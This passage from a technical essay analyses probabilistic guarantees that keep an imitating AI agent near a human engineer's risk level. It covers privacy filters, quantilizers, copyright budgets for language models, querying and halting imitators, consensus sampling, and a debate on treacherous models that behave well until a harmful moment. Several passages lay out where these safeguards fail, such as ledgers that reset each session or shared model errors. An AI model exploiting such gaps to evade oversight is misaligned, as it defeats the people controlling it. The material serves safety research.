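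Privacy researchers met the same difficulty with analysts who decide what to ask, and how precise an answer they need, after seeing earlier answers. Earlier composition theorems let the questions depend on previous answers, but required the number of questions and each value of ε to be fixed beforehand. To remove this restriction, Rogers, Roth and colleagues defined a privacy filter in *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016). The filter is a rule for whether to continue or halt, based on the values of ε chosen so far, that keeps the total loss within a budget. For the agent, halting means copying the engineer from then on.

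Adding up the chosen values provably gives a valid filter. *DDUO* (2021), which describes a system for tracking privacy loss as a program runs, notes that under this simple addition, choosing the values adaptively gives the same bound as fixing them in advance. The company can therefore let the agent choose ε for each command based on everything that has happened so far, as long as the sum never exceeds B.

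This filter deducts the full ε for each step whatever happens, while the ledger deducts the log ratio of the command actually issued, which is often less than ε and may be negative. A privacy filter can't easily do the same because it has to protect every pair of databases that differ in one record, whereas the company only has to compare one agent with one engineer.

For advanced composition, however, Rogers and colleagues showed that substituting the chosen values of ε into the formula doesn't give a valid filter. The formula limits the log ratio after a fixed number of steps, but an agent that can see its own running total could stop deviating just when the total is unusually high. The researchers constructed a valid filter whose bound grows at the same rate, with somewhat worse constants.

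Their second device, a privacy odometer, reports a running limit on the loss without a budget set in advance. It is sometimes slightly weaker than the filter, and they proved this is unavoidable. For the company, choosing B before the run is better than reading off the total afterwards.

Feldman and Zrnic later developed filters for Rényi privacy, according to *DDUO*. The two-sided formula uses the same measure, and the quantity to budget is R, half the sum of the squared ε values. If R never exceeds 0.5, a catastrophe with a baseline of one in a billion stays below 4 × 10^-7. The agent can reach that limit with 10,000 commands at ε = 0.01 or 100 commands at ε = 0.1, and choose between them during the run.

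### Choosing among whole plans

An agent can also stay within a budget by making one choice at the start, as the quantilizer did when it ranked complete plans for moving ten databases. With best-of-n, the company can draw 100 complete plans from the engineer's distribution and have the agent carry out the best, which uses ln 100, or 4.6 nats, for the whole run. Choosing the best of 100 at each of 1,000 commands could use 4,605 nats.

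To score the plans, the company needs a simulator of the servers and of everyone who affects them, because it can't have the engineer repeat the same month on the real servers a hundred times and then choose the result it likes best.

It also can't just simulate a hundred months and replay the commands from the best one. In the simulated month, the engineer may have deleted an old volume after seeing that the backup had succeeded. If the real backup fails, replaying the deletion destroys data that she would never have deleted after a failed backup.

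The agent therefore needs a whole policy, not a fixed list of commands. If a language model imitates the engineer, the software can produce a policy by fixing in advance the random numbers the model will use for sampling. Each list of random numbers then determines how the agent responds to anything the servers report. The software draws 100 of these lists, simulates a month with each and uses the best one on the real servers.

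The limit of 100 holds even if the simulator is wrong. A poor simulator leads to a poor choice of list, but each list is still at most 100 times as likely to be chosen as in a single draw. What happens on the real servers depends only on the list and the servers, so no event is more than 100 times as likely as it would be with the imitator acting alone.

Each time the agent repeats the selection, though, it uses more of the budget. If it draws 100 new plans every morning for a month, it can use 4.6 nats a day, or 138 in total. A simulation that goes wrong after a few days is a serious practical obstacle, because the obvious remedy is to plan again.

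### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, extended quantilizers to long sequences of decisions without needing to rank whole plans. Her setting is a finite Markov decision process, where the number of states and actions is finite and the next state depends only on the current state and action. Taylor's independent decisions are a simpler special case.

The designer knows the reward for each state but not the penalty, which represents whatever the designer forgot to specify. Kosoy assumes that the penalty depends on the state, as the reward does, that it is never negative, and that its average over time under a reference policy, such as the engineer's, is at most 1. Later steps usually count for less in this average.

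The quantilal policy does best against the worst such penalty. It maximises expected reward minus η times expected penalty, where η expresses how much the designer worries about the penalty. The worst case has a simple form. An adversary choosing the penalty would put all of it on the state whose frequency the agent increases most, relative to the engineer. If that state becomes w times as frequent, the expected penalty is w. The objective is therefore

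expected reward − η × w.

With η = 0.05, a policy that earns 10 and has w = 100 scores 5. A policy that earns 8 and has w = 20 scores 7, so it is better.

Kosoy proved that the best policy never needs to depend on earlier states. With geometric discounting, where each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, it doesn't need to depend on the time either. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may need to be random. An algorithm based on linear programming can compute it in time polynomial in the size of the decision process's description.

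Quantilal control penalizes the agent for changing how often states occur, not for the whole-run factor. In the locked-database example, where lost data is one of the states, w is about 1.2, while the whole-run factor is e^500.

However, the algorithm relies on demanding assumptions. As with other state ratios, the state has to include everything about the past that matters. The algorithm also needs a complete list of states and the probabilities of moving between them. If every possible condition of a company's servers is a separate state, there are too many states for polynomial time to help much, and nobody could write down the probabilities. Kosoy's result shows that quantilization isn't fundamentally harder to compute than ordinary optimization, but it doesn't give the company a method it can use.

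### Budgets for language models

The closest practical work is on copyright. A language model trained on a novel may reproduce pages of it, and the developer wants this to be nearly as unlikely as if the model had never seen the novel. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, call a model k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, its output distribution is within k bits of the distribution of a "safe" model trained without the work. Under the strict form of this definition, no event is more than 2^k times as likely as under the safe model. This bound is a whole-run budget with the safe model as the demonstrator, and 4.6 nats corresponds to k = 6.6.

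One method splits the training data in two and trains a model on each half, so that any given work is missing from at least one model's training data. The combined model gives each output the lower of the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that they add up to 1. It is therefore very unlikely to output a passage that only one of the two models has memorised.

Another method applies a threshold to complete outputs. It draws an output from an ordinary model and divides the output's probability under that model by its probability under each safe model. If the log of any of these ratios exceeds k bits, the method rejects the output and draws again. Redrawing raises the limit, as it did when software rejected badly formatted commands. If the method accepts a share ν of outputs, the limit rises from k to k + log₂(1/ν) bits.

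Vyas and colleagues tested this on an image generator trained on small photographs, to which they had added enough copies of two images to make up about 2% of the data. With k = 500, the method rejected 3.5% of outputs, and none of 2,000 images from the filtered model copied either duplicated image. The remaining images looked much as before.

A budget of 500 bits for the whole run allows an outcome to become about 10^150 times more likely than under the safe model. That may still limit copying, because a safe model would produce a particular image by chance with an estimated probability of around 2^-7680. But it places no limit on a catastrophe with a baseline probability of one in a billion, because about 30 bits are enough to make that certain.

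Text differs from server work in the same way. Vyas and colleagues also combined two language models token by token. For their larger pair, the average bound per token was about 7% of the average uncertainty about the next token, and the prediction loss improved from 3.2 to 3.16. The permitted factor grows with the length of the text, but the chance of reproducing a long passage by accident shrinks much faster than that factor grows. The engineer's chance of losing the data doesn't shrink as the run gets longer, so a budget that grows with every token won't protect the data.

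*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) enforces a fixed budget while the model writes. The method uses a large "risky" model trained on mixed data and a small safe model trained only on openly licensed text. For each token, it considers the distributions whose KL divergence from the safe model is within the current allowance and picks the one closest to the risky model's. This distribution is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities.

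Unused allowance carries over to later tokens. The method also deducts a "prefix debt" at the start if the risky model assigns parts of the prompt a much higher probability than the safe model does, since this suggests that the risky model has memorised the source. The deduction matters because copying tended to begin early in the output.

In tests, this banking rule gave a better trade-off between copying and quality than either a fixed allowance per token or a lump sum. The lump-sum version used the risky model until the budget ran out and the safe model after that. This is evidence for allocating the budget adaptively, though only in texts of up to 200 tokens.

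The method costs some quality but much less than using the safe model alone. With Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model and a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters, He and colleagues looked at settings that removed at least 75% of the excess copying:

| Method | Share of factual claims supported | Fluency, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| TokenSwap, the best rival | 0.44 | 3.77 |
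| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 |

Generation took about 1.1 times as long as with the risky model alone.

The budgets they tried ranged from 0.1 to 20 per token, or 20 to 4,000 for a whole text. The main guarantee limits only the KL divergence, so it gives little protection against rare events. They also tested a version that limits the largest ratio, which is the kind of guarantee the company needs. Its trade-off was better for fluency but worse for factual accuracy. Even a total budget of 20 would let that ratio reach at least a million.

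*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can be near access-free and still enable verbatim copying. The definition covers only a single prompt chosen independently of the training data, not a series of prompts. Each prompt gets a fresh budget, so a user who sends 100 prompts has 100 budgets and may be able to assemble a protected text from the answers.

The server agent has the same weakness if its ledger restarts with each session. A budget of 4.6 nats per daily session allows 138 nats over a 30-day month, and damage from Monday's session is still there on Tuesday. The ledger therefore has to cover the whole period over which harm can build up. Agents that work on the same servers have to share a ledger.

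### The same factor limits success

The guarantee applies to every event, so it limits the chance of success in the same way as the chance of the catastrophe. If the engineer would complete some task once in a million tries, an agent with B = 4.6 completes it at most once in 10,000 tries.

| Budget, in nats | Factor | Limit on a one-in-a-billion catastrophe | Limit on a one-in-a-million success |
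|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 2 | 2 × 10^-9 | 0.000002 |
| 4.6 | 100 | 10^-7 | 0.0001 |
| 9.2 | 10,000 | 10^-5 | 0.01 |
| 13.8 | 1 million | 0.001 | 1 |

To make a task certain when the engineer succeeds with probability p_S, the agent needs a budget that lets it multiply her probability of success by at least 1/p_S. If she would cause the catastrophe with probability p_D, the limit on the agent's probability of causing it is then at least p_D/p_S. A budget is therefore useful only for tasks that the engineer would achieve far more often than she would cause the catastrophe. For example, guaranteeing a repair that she completes 30% of the time takes only 1.2 nats and raises the limit to a little over three times p_D.

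Many small improvements also use up the budget. Suppose a run contains 50 separate decisions, and the engineer has an even chance of making the best choice in each. An agent that always makes the best choice uses 0.69 nats per decision, so 4.6 nats is enough for six decisions. Getting all 50 right would take 35 nats. Over a long run, the agent can be much better than the engineer at a few things or slightly better at many.

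One objection to quantilizers starts from this limit. It holds that a q-quantilizer does about as well at any goal as a perfect optimizer restricted to strategies that it can describe in log₂(1/q) bits. For the top 1%, that is 6.6 bits. The argument works in both directions:

- Take a fixed pseudo-random list of strategies. One from the top 1% should appear within the first few hundred entries, and its position in the list takes only a few more than 6.6 bits to write down. An optimizer with that many bits can therefore pick it.
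- If short descriptions are likely under the base distribution, the best short strategy has a substantial share of the probability. A sufficiently selective quantilizer will then choose that strategy or one that scores as well.

Researchers had already considered restricting an AI system's output and found it unsatisfactory, so the objection concludes that quantilizers fail too.

The comparison is accurate about how much selection a budget allows, but it is a weaker guide to harm. The first direction works because the list comes from the base distribution. If that distribution is the engineer's, the optimizer chooses among things she might have done. An optimizer that could write any short program might choose one she would never run, which the ledger would forbid. The equivalence also ignores a constant number of bits, which could easily be larger than 6.6.

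The second direction is more worrying when the reference is a model rather than the engineer. Cohen and colleagues' Bayesian imitator favours short programs, so it gives at least 2^(−Δ) of its probability to a reward-seeking program that is Δ bits longer. A budget of 6.6 bits could raise that probability to about 2^(6.6−Δ), which is about one in ten million at Δ = 30. At Δ = 6, the budget would allow the agent to seek reward in every run.

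## Imitators that ask or stop when they are unsure

A budget limits how far the agent can move from the probabilities it uses for the engineer's actions. If those probabilities come from a single learned model of her, the agent inherits that model's mistakes. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen and colleagues, uses many models instead, and its imitator can ask the engineer for help when the models disagree.

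### How the imitator decides when to ask

The imitator starts with a list of possible demonstrator policies, called models, and gives each a prior weight, with the weights adding up to 1. When the imitator queries the engineer, she chooses the command. The imitator then multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to her choice, and rescales the weights to add up to 1 again. These new weights are the posterior. Commands that the imitator chose itself don't change the weights, because they carry no information about her.

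Next, the imitator ranks the models by posterior weight and selects a top set. A model belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The set is larger when α is smaller.

For each action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it, and takes the action on its own with that probability. If the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1, and the remainder is θ, the probability of a query.

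Suppose the engineer tests the backup at 10% of steps, and the imitator has three models of her, in which she tests at 10%, 9% and 0% of steps. Their posterior weights are 0.7, 0.2995 and 0.0005. With α = 0.001, the model in which she never tests has too little weight to enter the top set. The minimums are then 9% for testing and 90% for doing something else, so θ is 1%. With α = 0.0001, that model enters the top set, the minimum for testing drops to zero, and θ rises to 10%.

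### The factor 1 + θ

As long as the true model is in the top set, no minimum can exceed the engineer's own probability. A query adds θ times her probability, because she then chooses as she normally would. So

π(a|h) ≤ π_D(a|h) + θ π_D(a|h) = (1 + θ) π_D(a|h).

This is a one-sided per-action bound with ε = ln(1 + θ), where θ depends on the history. In a fair environment, the per-action factors multiply over the run, so the agent is at most (1 + θ_1) × (1 + θ_2) × … × (1 + θ_T) times as likely as the engineer to produce any particular run.

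The backup example reaches this limit. With θ at 1%, the agent does something other than test with probability 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.90, or 90.9%, compared with the engineer's 90%. If θ stays at 1%, the agent's probability of going 200 steps without a test is 5.2 in a billion, which is 1.01^200, or 7.3, times the engineer's. The agent makes only about two queries in those 200 steps, too few to tell whether she tests 9% or 10% of the time.

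Asking a careful person can raise the risk. The agent asks because it has given testing too little probability, and the engineer doesn't make up for that when asked, since she tests her usual 10% of the time.

### What the theorems guarantee

The bounds depend on the number of actions |A|, the prior weight w of the true model, and α, through a single quantity:

s = |A| α^(−3) (24/w + 12).

Theorem 1 limits querying by showing that the expected sum of θ³ is at most s, however long the imitator runs. The imitator may therefore keep asking forever, but less and less often.

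Everything else relies on the true model staying in the top set. Theorem 2 shows that it stays there forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's starting weight. The proof uses the fact that the inverse of the true model's posterior weight never rises on average. For example, if w is 0.1 and α is 0.001, the inverse starts at 10 and must reach 1,000 before the true model can leave the top set. The chance that it ever does so is at most 1%.

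The cube in Theorem 1 arises because the imitator learns only from queries. If it saw the engineer's choice at every step, the proof would bound the sum of squared disagreements, θ². It sees her choice only with probability θ, so the proof bounds the sum of θ × θ² = θ³ instead.

A finite sum of θ³ doesn't make the sum of θ finite. If θ is 1/√t at step t, the cubes add up to about 2.6 over all time, but θ itself adds up to about 199 over the first 10,000 steps and keeps growing. The growth does have a limit. The cube of an average is never more than the average of the cubes, so if the cubes add up to at most s over t steps, then

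θ_1 + … + θ_t ≤ t^(2/3) s^(1/3).

The logarithm of 1 + θ is at most θ, so this sum also limits the exponent of the whole-run factor. A thousand times as many steps raises the limit a hundredfold, whereas a fixed ε would raise it a thousandfold. (A proof sketch in the paper gives the growth as t², but the full derivation has t^(2/3).)

There is one more obstacle before this becomes a limit on a catastrophe. Theorem 1 is an average over all runs, and the catastrophic runs may be those with unusually many queries. If P is the probability that the catastrophe happens while the true model stays in the top set, the sum of θ³ could average as much as s/P in those runs. The proof therefore arrives at

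P ≤ p_D × exp(t^(2/3) (s/P)^(1/3)),

with P on both sides. Solving for P gives Theorem 5:

P ≤ t² s / (27 (ln z − ln ln(1 + z))³), where z = (t² s / (27 p_D))^(1/3).

This limit goes to zero as the baseline p_D does, but extremely slowly. With a fixed whole-run factor, an engineer who is a thousand times safer makes the limit a thousand times lower. Under Theorem 5, lowering the limit that much requires a p_D with roughly ten times as many zeros after the decimal point.

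### The theorem with numbers in it

With two actions, a prior weight of 0.1 and α = 0.001, s is 5 × 10^11, and the exponent after 1,000 steps is at least 100 × 7,958, or about 796,000 nats. But θ can't exceed 1, so the factor can't exceed 2 per step, which trivially limits the exponent to 693 nats over the same 1,000 steps. The theorem's exponent falls below this trivial limit after about 1.5 × 10^12 steps, when both are around a trillion nats.

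For a baseline of one in a billion, Theorem 5 gives an upper bound of about 4 trillion on the probability of the catastrophe. The baseline would have to be under 10^-346,000 for the bound to be below 1 at 1,000 steps.

Knowing more about the engineer in advance hardly helps. Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with a series of consecutive queries, which would usually raise w, the weight of the true model. But even w = 1 would lower the exponent only from 796,000 to 416,000 nats.

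At α = 0.001, the 1% chance that the true model leaves the top set is also added to the bound, and it is ten million times the baseline. Reducing it to one in a billion would require α = 10^-10, which multiplies the exponent by ten million.

Theorem 5 is the first such limit that Cohen and colleagues knew of for a world that never restarts, but it gives no usable number for the server agent.

### The travel agency

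Cohen and colleagues also tested the algorithm on a toy problem, where it performed far better than the proof guarantees. The demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients of a travel agency. Each recommendation answers four yes-or-no questions: whether the restaurant has many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, and unfamiliar local specialities, and whether it is Instagrammable. For each client and question, the demonstrator says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3^12, or 531,441, possible models. A client quits once the recommendations are over 100 times more likely under some other pattern than under the one that client wants.

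After 1,000 steps in one run, the predictions of the models in the top set still differed for one client. The models gave one combination of answers probabilities from 11% to 44%, so the imitator chose that combination by itself only 11% of the time.

Over 20 random seeds with α = 10^-14, the imitator made about 487 queries per run of 32,768 steps, or 1.5% of the steps, and no client ever quit. At five of every eight steps, no client wants a restaurant and all the models agree, so the imitator queried on about 4% of the real decisions.

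If all the models start with equal weight, Theorem 1 would allow about 6 × 10^19 queries in a run of this length. The actual number of queries therefore shows how far this problem is from the worst case that the proof has to cover, not how tight the theorem could be made in general.

Better bounds on querying would not be enough, though. The expected sum of θ equals the expected number of queries, and ln(1 + θ) is always between 0.69θ and θ. With 487 queries, the average exponent of the product is between 337 and 487 nats, which makes the bound vacuous for any baseline the company cares about. The product assumes that the imitator errs toward the catastrophe at every disagreement, and nothing in the travel agency makes that happen.

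No clients were lost in the 20 runs, but this is evidence only against common failures. By the 3/n rule, it is consistent with a loss in up to about 15% of runs. The true model was also on the imitator's list from the start.

### Stopping instead of asking

The factor 1 + θ comes entirely from the queries. Suppose the agent halts wherever it would have asked. A command that it issues then has probability equal to the minimum over the top set, which is at most the engineer's probability if the true model is in the set. Every per-step ratio is at most 1, and so is their product. Therefore

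P_π(catastrophe before any halt) ≤ p_D

for a run of any length. In the backup example, the agent goes 200 steps without a test or a halt with probability 0.9^200, exactly the same as the engineer.

An agent that never asks the engineer doesn't learn, so its top set stays fixed during the run. The company has to train it beforehand, with the engineer answering queries, and the chance of losing the true model during training is still up to α/w.

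An imitator that stops when it is unsure rarely finishes a long run. If it stops with the same probability θ at every step, it reaches step T with probability (1 − θ)^T.

| θ per step | Runs that reach 1,000 steps | Runs that reach 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004% | practically none |
| 0.001 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 61% |
| 0.00001 | 99% | 95% |

Restarting until a run succeeds brings the compounding back. At θ = 0.001, a job of 5,000 steps needs about 149 attempts on average, and each attempt can cause the catastrophe with probability up to p_D. The probability of catastrophe over the whole job is therefore at most about 149 p_D. This factor is almost the same as the one for the agent that asks, which is 1.001^5,000, or about 148.

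Halting can also cause damage. The guarantee covers only what happens before the halt, and the engineer never stops in the middle of a migration, so comparing the agent with her doesn't limit the risk afterward. Suppose a database migration takes 20 commands, and a half-migrated database, left alone, loses its data one time in a thousand. At θ = 0.001, the agent halts partway through about 2% of migrations, so the risk from halting alone is 2 in 100,000 per migration, or 20,000 times a baseline of one in a billion. To avoid this, the agent would have to check before the first command that its models agree about the whole migration, including how it would respond to anything that might go wrong.

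Many agents may stop at the same time. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano asked whether waiting is safe if all the aligned systems wait at once. Copies of the server agent have the same models, so an alert in a new format could stop all of them on the day the alert matters most.

A compromise is to let the engineer take over at the first halt and finish the run herself. The probability of a particular run can then rise only by the chance of a handover at each step. These chances add up instead of multiplying, so the whole-run factor is at most 1 + θ_1 + … + θ_T. At θ = 0.001 and 5,000 steps, this is 6, compared with 148 if she gives control back after each answer. She was also at least as likely as the agent to reach the situation she takes over in, which isn't guaranteed when a ledger runs out of budget. But the agent completes only about 1,000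 of the 5,000 steps on average, and she has to do the rest.

### The answer that would remove the factor

In principle, the agent could keep asking and still have a factor of exactly 1. The person who answers would have to supply only the probability that the minimums left out:

leftover probability of a = (π_D(a|h) − minimum for a) / θ.

Adding θ times this leftover to the minimum gives π_D(a|h), so every action is exactly as likely as it is under the engineer. In the backup example, the minimum for doing something else is already the full 90%. All of the missing 1% goes to testing, so the correct answer to every query is "test the backup".

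The engineer can't give answers like this, because she would need to know her own probabilities to within a fraction of a percent, along with the agent's minimums. Cohen and colleagues describe a travel agent who works by intuition and couldn't write her probabilities down. If the company knew her probabilities, it wouldn't need to ask her. The method suits a demonstrator that is a slow, compute-heavy program with readable probabilities. Speculative decoding, a way of speeding up language models, uses the same correction.

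The agent can also avoid the factor by handing the engineer every decision on which the models in the top set disagree at all, instead of only a random share θ of them. The engineer then makes the whole choice with her ordinary probabilities. But models that predict probabilities nearly always disagree a little, for example by giving the same action 9% and 10%, so the agent would ask at nearly every step.

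### How many questions it takes

Much of the 2021 debate was about treacherous models, which predict the demonstrator correctly until a moment when a wrong prediction would do great harm. While the true model is in the top set, the imitator can't act on a treacherous model's prediction alone, because it takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns, which is never higher than the true model's. Treacherous models can still lead to more queries, and Christiano doubted that answering them all would be practical.

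He described N models, one of them correct, and N decisions. On one decision, unknown in advance, all the wrong models make the same catastrophic prediction. On each of the others, a single wrong model predicts something other than the right action. The imitator can't tell the two kinds of decision apart, so it has to ask every time. The number of queries therefore grows in proportion to 1/w, and he guessed that w for a realistic model of a human is below 2^(−10^14).

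Cohen accepted the conclusion and said his own bound was even worse, but he found the example preposterous as a description of learning. Early on, a single observation would rule out at least half of the models that outweigh the true one, so w would grow exponentially. He might be left with models that each err at a different moment, but only after that early stage. The number of queries would then depend on how much more weight the treacherous models had than the correct one, and he thought a number proportional to that ratio was bearable.

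Christiano disagreed about the ratio. If the models are a trillion bits long, he wouldn't be surprised if the correct one took 100 bits more to specify than a treacherous one. The ratio would then be 2^100, which means about 10^30 queries. Cohen expected the treacherous model to take more bits, because it has to work out the truth and also when to betray it. Christiano replied that part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, because a short program may generate a long one and run it, as a compressed description of a human would.

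They also disagreed about when treacherous models would err. Cohen argued that the models have no reason to spread out their errors. Doing so would exhaust the engineer's patience, but a model that errs is found out at once, so the benefit would go to other models later. If many of them err at the same especially valuable moment, one query exposes them all. Christiano answered that a moment when a query is nearly certain is a bad time to err. If there are a billion competent treacherous models and the company can make a billion queries, he expected the company to lose at least as much as the billionth-best opportunity offers.

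This part of the argument depends on what goals such models would have, which neither of them could settle. Christiano's counting example needs no assumption about those goals, and it shows that an argument from the prior weight alone cannot prove that the number of queries will be small.

Kosoy sketched a way to use more information. The sketch assumes that there are two actions, every model is deterministic, the treacherous models have a combined weight of at most m, and the true model has a weight of at least w. The imitator adds up the weights of the surviving models that support each action. It acts if one action leads by more than m, since the treacherous models can't have produced such a lead, or if all the surviving models agree. Otherwise it asks. At first, the two totals are nearly equal whenever it asks, so each answer eliminates about half the weight. Once the remaining weight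 is close to m, each answer eliminates at least one model. The imitator makes roughly log₂(1/m) + m/w queries in total, or about 107 if m is 1% and w is 0.01%.

Christiano agreed that this settles the number of queries for deterministic people, and expected something like (m/w)² for people who act at random. But he still gave significant probability to a ratio of 2^100 or more. He also worried that running all the necessary models could multiply the computation for every decision by the same ratio, because efficient learning methods probably run one hypothesis most of the time, as neural network training does. Kosoy answered that an efficient algorithm can probably consider several plausible hypotheses without running every one, but called her own ideas about neural networks speculative.

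He also asked how many queries it would take to hold the risk to 1 + ε times the demonstrator's, and supposed it would be at least 1/ε. Cohen thought his approach could achieve such a limit but hadn't proved it, and was 75% confident that the weakness lay in the proof technique, not the algorithm.

### When every model is wrong

All these guarantees assume realizability, meaning that the engineer's exact policy is on the imitator's list. Cohen and colleagues call this infeasible in many contexts, because any computational model of a person will differ from the person somewhere. They hope that an imitator whose best model is nearly right will still keep bad events unlikely, but they leave that question open.

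The assumption matters because the imitator asks only when its models disagree. Suppose every model gives a one-in-a-million chance that the engineer deletes a certain volume, when the true chance is one in a billion. The minimum is then one in a million and θ is zero, so the agent deletes the volume a thousand times as often as she would, and it neither asks nor, in the stopping version, stops. Neural networks trained on the same records could easily share an error like this in situations the records don't cover.

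The company also has to choose α well below w without knowing w, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general way to estimate w. One commenter in the debate thought most of the danger lies in how ordinary neural network training differs from ideal Bayesian learning. Whether any of the theorems apply to a server agent built on a language model depends on that difference.

### Asking a mentor about unfamiliar situations

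An agent can also decide when to ask by comparing the current situation with earlier ones. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can query a mentor at any step. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. It never observes the chances. The paper assumes local generalization instead of using a list of weighted models: if the mentor's action was right in one situation, taking it in another reduces the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step by an amount at most proportional to the distance between the two situations.

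Their first theorem shows that if the share of steps on which the agent queries the mentor goes to zero, then in the worst case its chance of catastrophe approaches 1, even though the mentor would avoid catastrophe with certainty. The proof is an example of compounding. It divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with two actions, and knowing the right action in one region doesn't help in the others. For example, with a million steps, 1,000 queries and 32,000 regions, the agent has to guess in nearly all of the regions. By local generalization, each wrong guess adds at most about 1 in 64,000 to the risk, but the agent makes about half a million of them, so the probability that it avoids catastrophe for the whole run is only about 2%.

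The positive theorem requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense. The class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension with situations that aren't too concentrated. (Both dimensions measure how many patterns of behaviour the class can fit.) The agent uses a standard learning method that gives more weight to policies that have predicted the mentor well. It asks the mentor at random now and then, and also whenever the current situation is far from every earlier query in which the mentor took the proposed action. The learning method limits the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits how bad each one can be.

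With both limits, the difference between the mentor's and the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run goes to zero as the run gets longer, and so does the share of steps with a query. The agent's added risk therefore doesn't compound. The agent is more cautious at each step when the planned run is longer.

The rates are slow, however. If n numbers describe a situation, the difference shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), leaving out constants and logarithms. For a million steps, these formulas give a difference of 0.01 and 100,000 queries when n = 1, and a difference of 0.52 and about 720,000 queries when n = 10. Describing a company's servers would take far more than ten numbers. The bound also applies to a difference, so it has the usual weakness for rare events. Even at n = 1, shrinking the difference to one in a billion would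 take about 10^27 steps.

Plaut and colleagues also compare the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations. If the agent has neglected the backup for 200 steps, they compare its next action with what the mentor would do given the same neglected backup. This comparison doesn't count the fact that the mentor would have tested the backup long before, whereas a per-action bound multiplied over the run does. They leave open whether an agent can achieve both low regret and few queries when its actions have lasting effects on the situations it meets.

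### Several models instead of one mentor

The company could also do without the engineer and compare several independently built agents. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that some number of the available models are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It then looks up the probability that each model gives to this output, and accepts it with probability

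average of the s lowest probabilities / average of all the probabilities,

where s is now the number of safe models. If it rejects the output, it draws again, and after K rejections it abstains.

The acceptance rule serves the same purpose as the minimum over the top set. In a single round, the algorithm produces any given output with probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it, which can't exceed the average over the safest s models. Over K rounds, the probability is at most K times as high. This gives the main theorem, which says that for any set of unsafe outputs, the risk is at most K times the average risk of the safest s models.

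A second theorem limits abstention if most of the models are safe and their distributions overlap. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9^K, where K is the number of rounds. Keeping this probability below 1% takes 44 rounds, and the risk may then be up to 44 times that of the safe models.

This guarantee covers one prompt. Kalai and colleagues warn that repeated use can accumulate unsafe responses, and they leave agents to future work. If the server agent used the algorithm for each of 1,000 commands, the factors would multiply. If a single round succeeds 10% of the time, the factor per command can't exceed 10 however many rounds there are, because extra rounds only repeat the same draw. The factor for the whole run would then be at most 10^1,000, which is smaller than 44^1,000 but no more useful. With K = 1, the factor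 is 1 for a run of any length, but the agent would abstain at nine commands out of ten, which makes it the stopping imitator with θ = 0.9.

Applying the algorithm once, to a plan for the whole job, would give a single factor of K. But Kalai and colleagues say the overlap between language models not designed to agree may be exponentially small in the length of the output. Two careful engineers would almost never write the same 1,000 commands, so the algorithm would nearly always abstain.

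Averaging over safe models also raises a problem that doesn't occur with one engineer. The standard of comparison may follow a different safe model at each command, and Kosoy pointed out in the 2021 debate that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each comes from a harmless hypothesis. For example, one engineer might keep the spare copy of the data on volume 1 and temporary files on volume 2, while another does the opposite. An agent that follows the first engineer when it saves the copy and the second when it clears temporary files will delete the copy. Setting s to 1 avoids this, because the lowest probability is no higher than any model's, but then one bad model can make the algorithm abstain every time.

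In a small test, Kalai and colleagues set up an image generator as three sources, one of which secretly encoded a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one over 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round and on none with four. The test was deliberately easy, since the bad source gave zero probability to any picture except its own.

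*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that the algorithm abstains too often, and that unsafe models can jointly weaken it by giving safe answers very low probabilities. The proposed variant never abstains, and instead returns one of the rejected outputs after K rejections. This adds a term of up to (1 − Z)^K to the bound on its risk, where Z is the chance that a single round succeeds. At Z = 0.1, that term is about 1% per prompt after 44 rounds, and getting it below one in a billion takes 197 rounds.

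## Bounding only the decisions that matter to a catastrophe

Most of the server agent's commands read logs, list files or restart services, and have no effect on whether the company loses its data. The exponent Tε still includes them. If the company can show that only a few decisions in each run affect the risk, it can leave the others out of the exponent.

### Which decisions count

Let V(h) be the probability of the catastrophe if the agent works until the history is h and the engineer then takes over for the rest of the run. At the start of the run, V equals the baseline p_D. At the end, it is 1 if the data is gone and 0 if it isn't.

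Let Q(h, a) be the same probability if the agent first issues command a and the engineer takes over afterwards. V(h) is the average of Q(h, a) over the commands she might choose. A decision is relevant if Q(h, a) differs between the available commands. The agent's choice raises V, on average, by the factor

g(h) = Σ π(a|h) Q(h, a) / V(h).

For example, suppose the engineer takes a snapshot before a risky upgrade 90% of the time. The chance of losing the data is one in a billion with the snapshot and one in ten million without it, so V is 1.09 × 10^-8. At ε = 0.1, the agent may skip the snapshot 11.05% of the time instead of 10%. That raises the average to 1.19 × 10^-8, so g is about 1.096. Next, the agent has to name the snapshot. If the name has no effect on the risk, g is 1, even if the agent never picks a name that she would use. But the name would matter if it could later confuse her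 into deleting the wrong snapshot, and V accounts for this because it includes everything she does after taking over.

The factor g can't exceed e^ε, because Q(h, a) is a non-negative cost and the per-action bound covers every such cost. (If V(h) is zero, the bound also prevents the agent from causing the catastrophe from there, and we set g to 1.)

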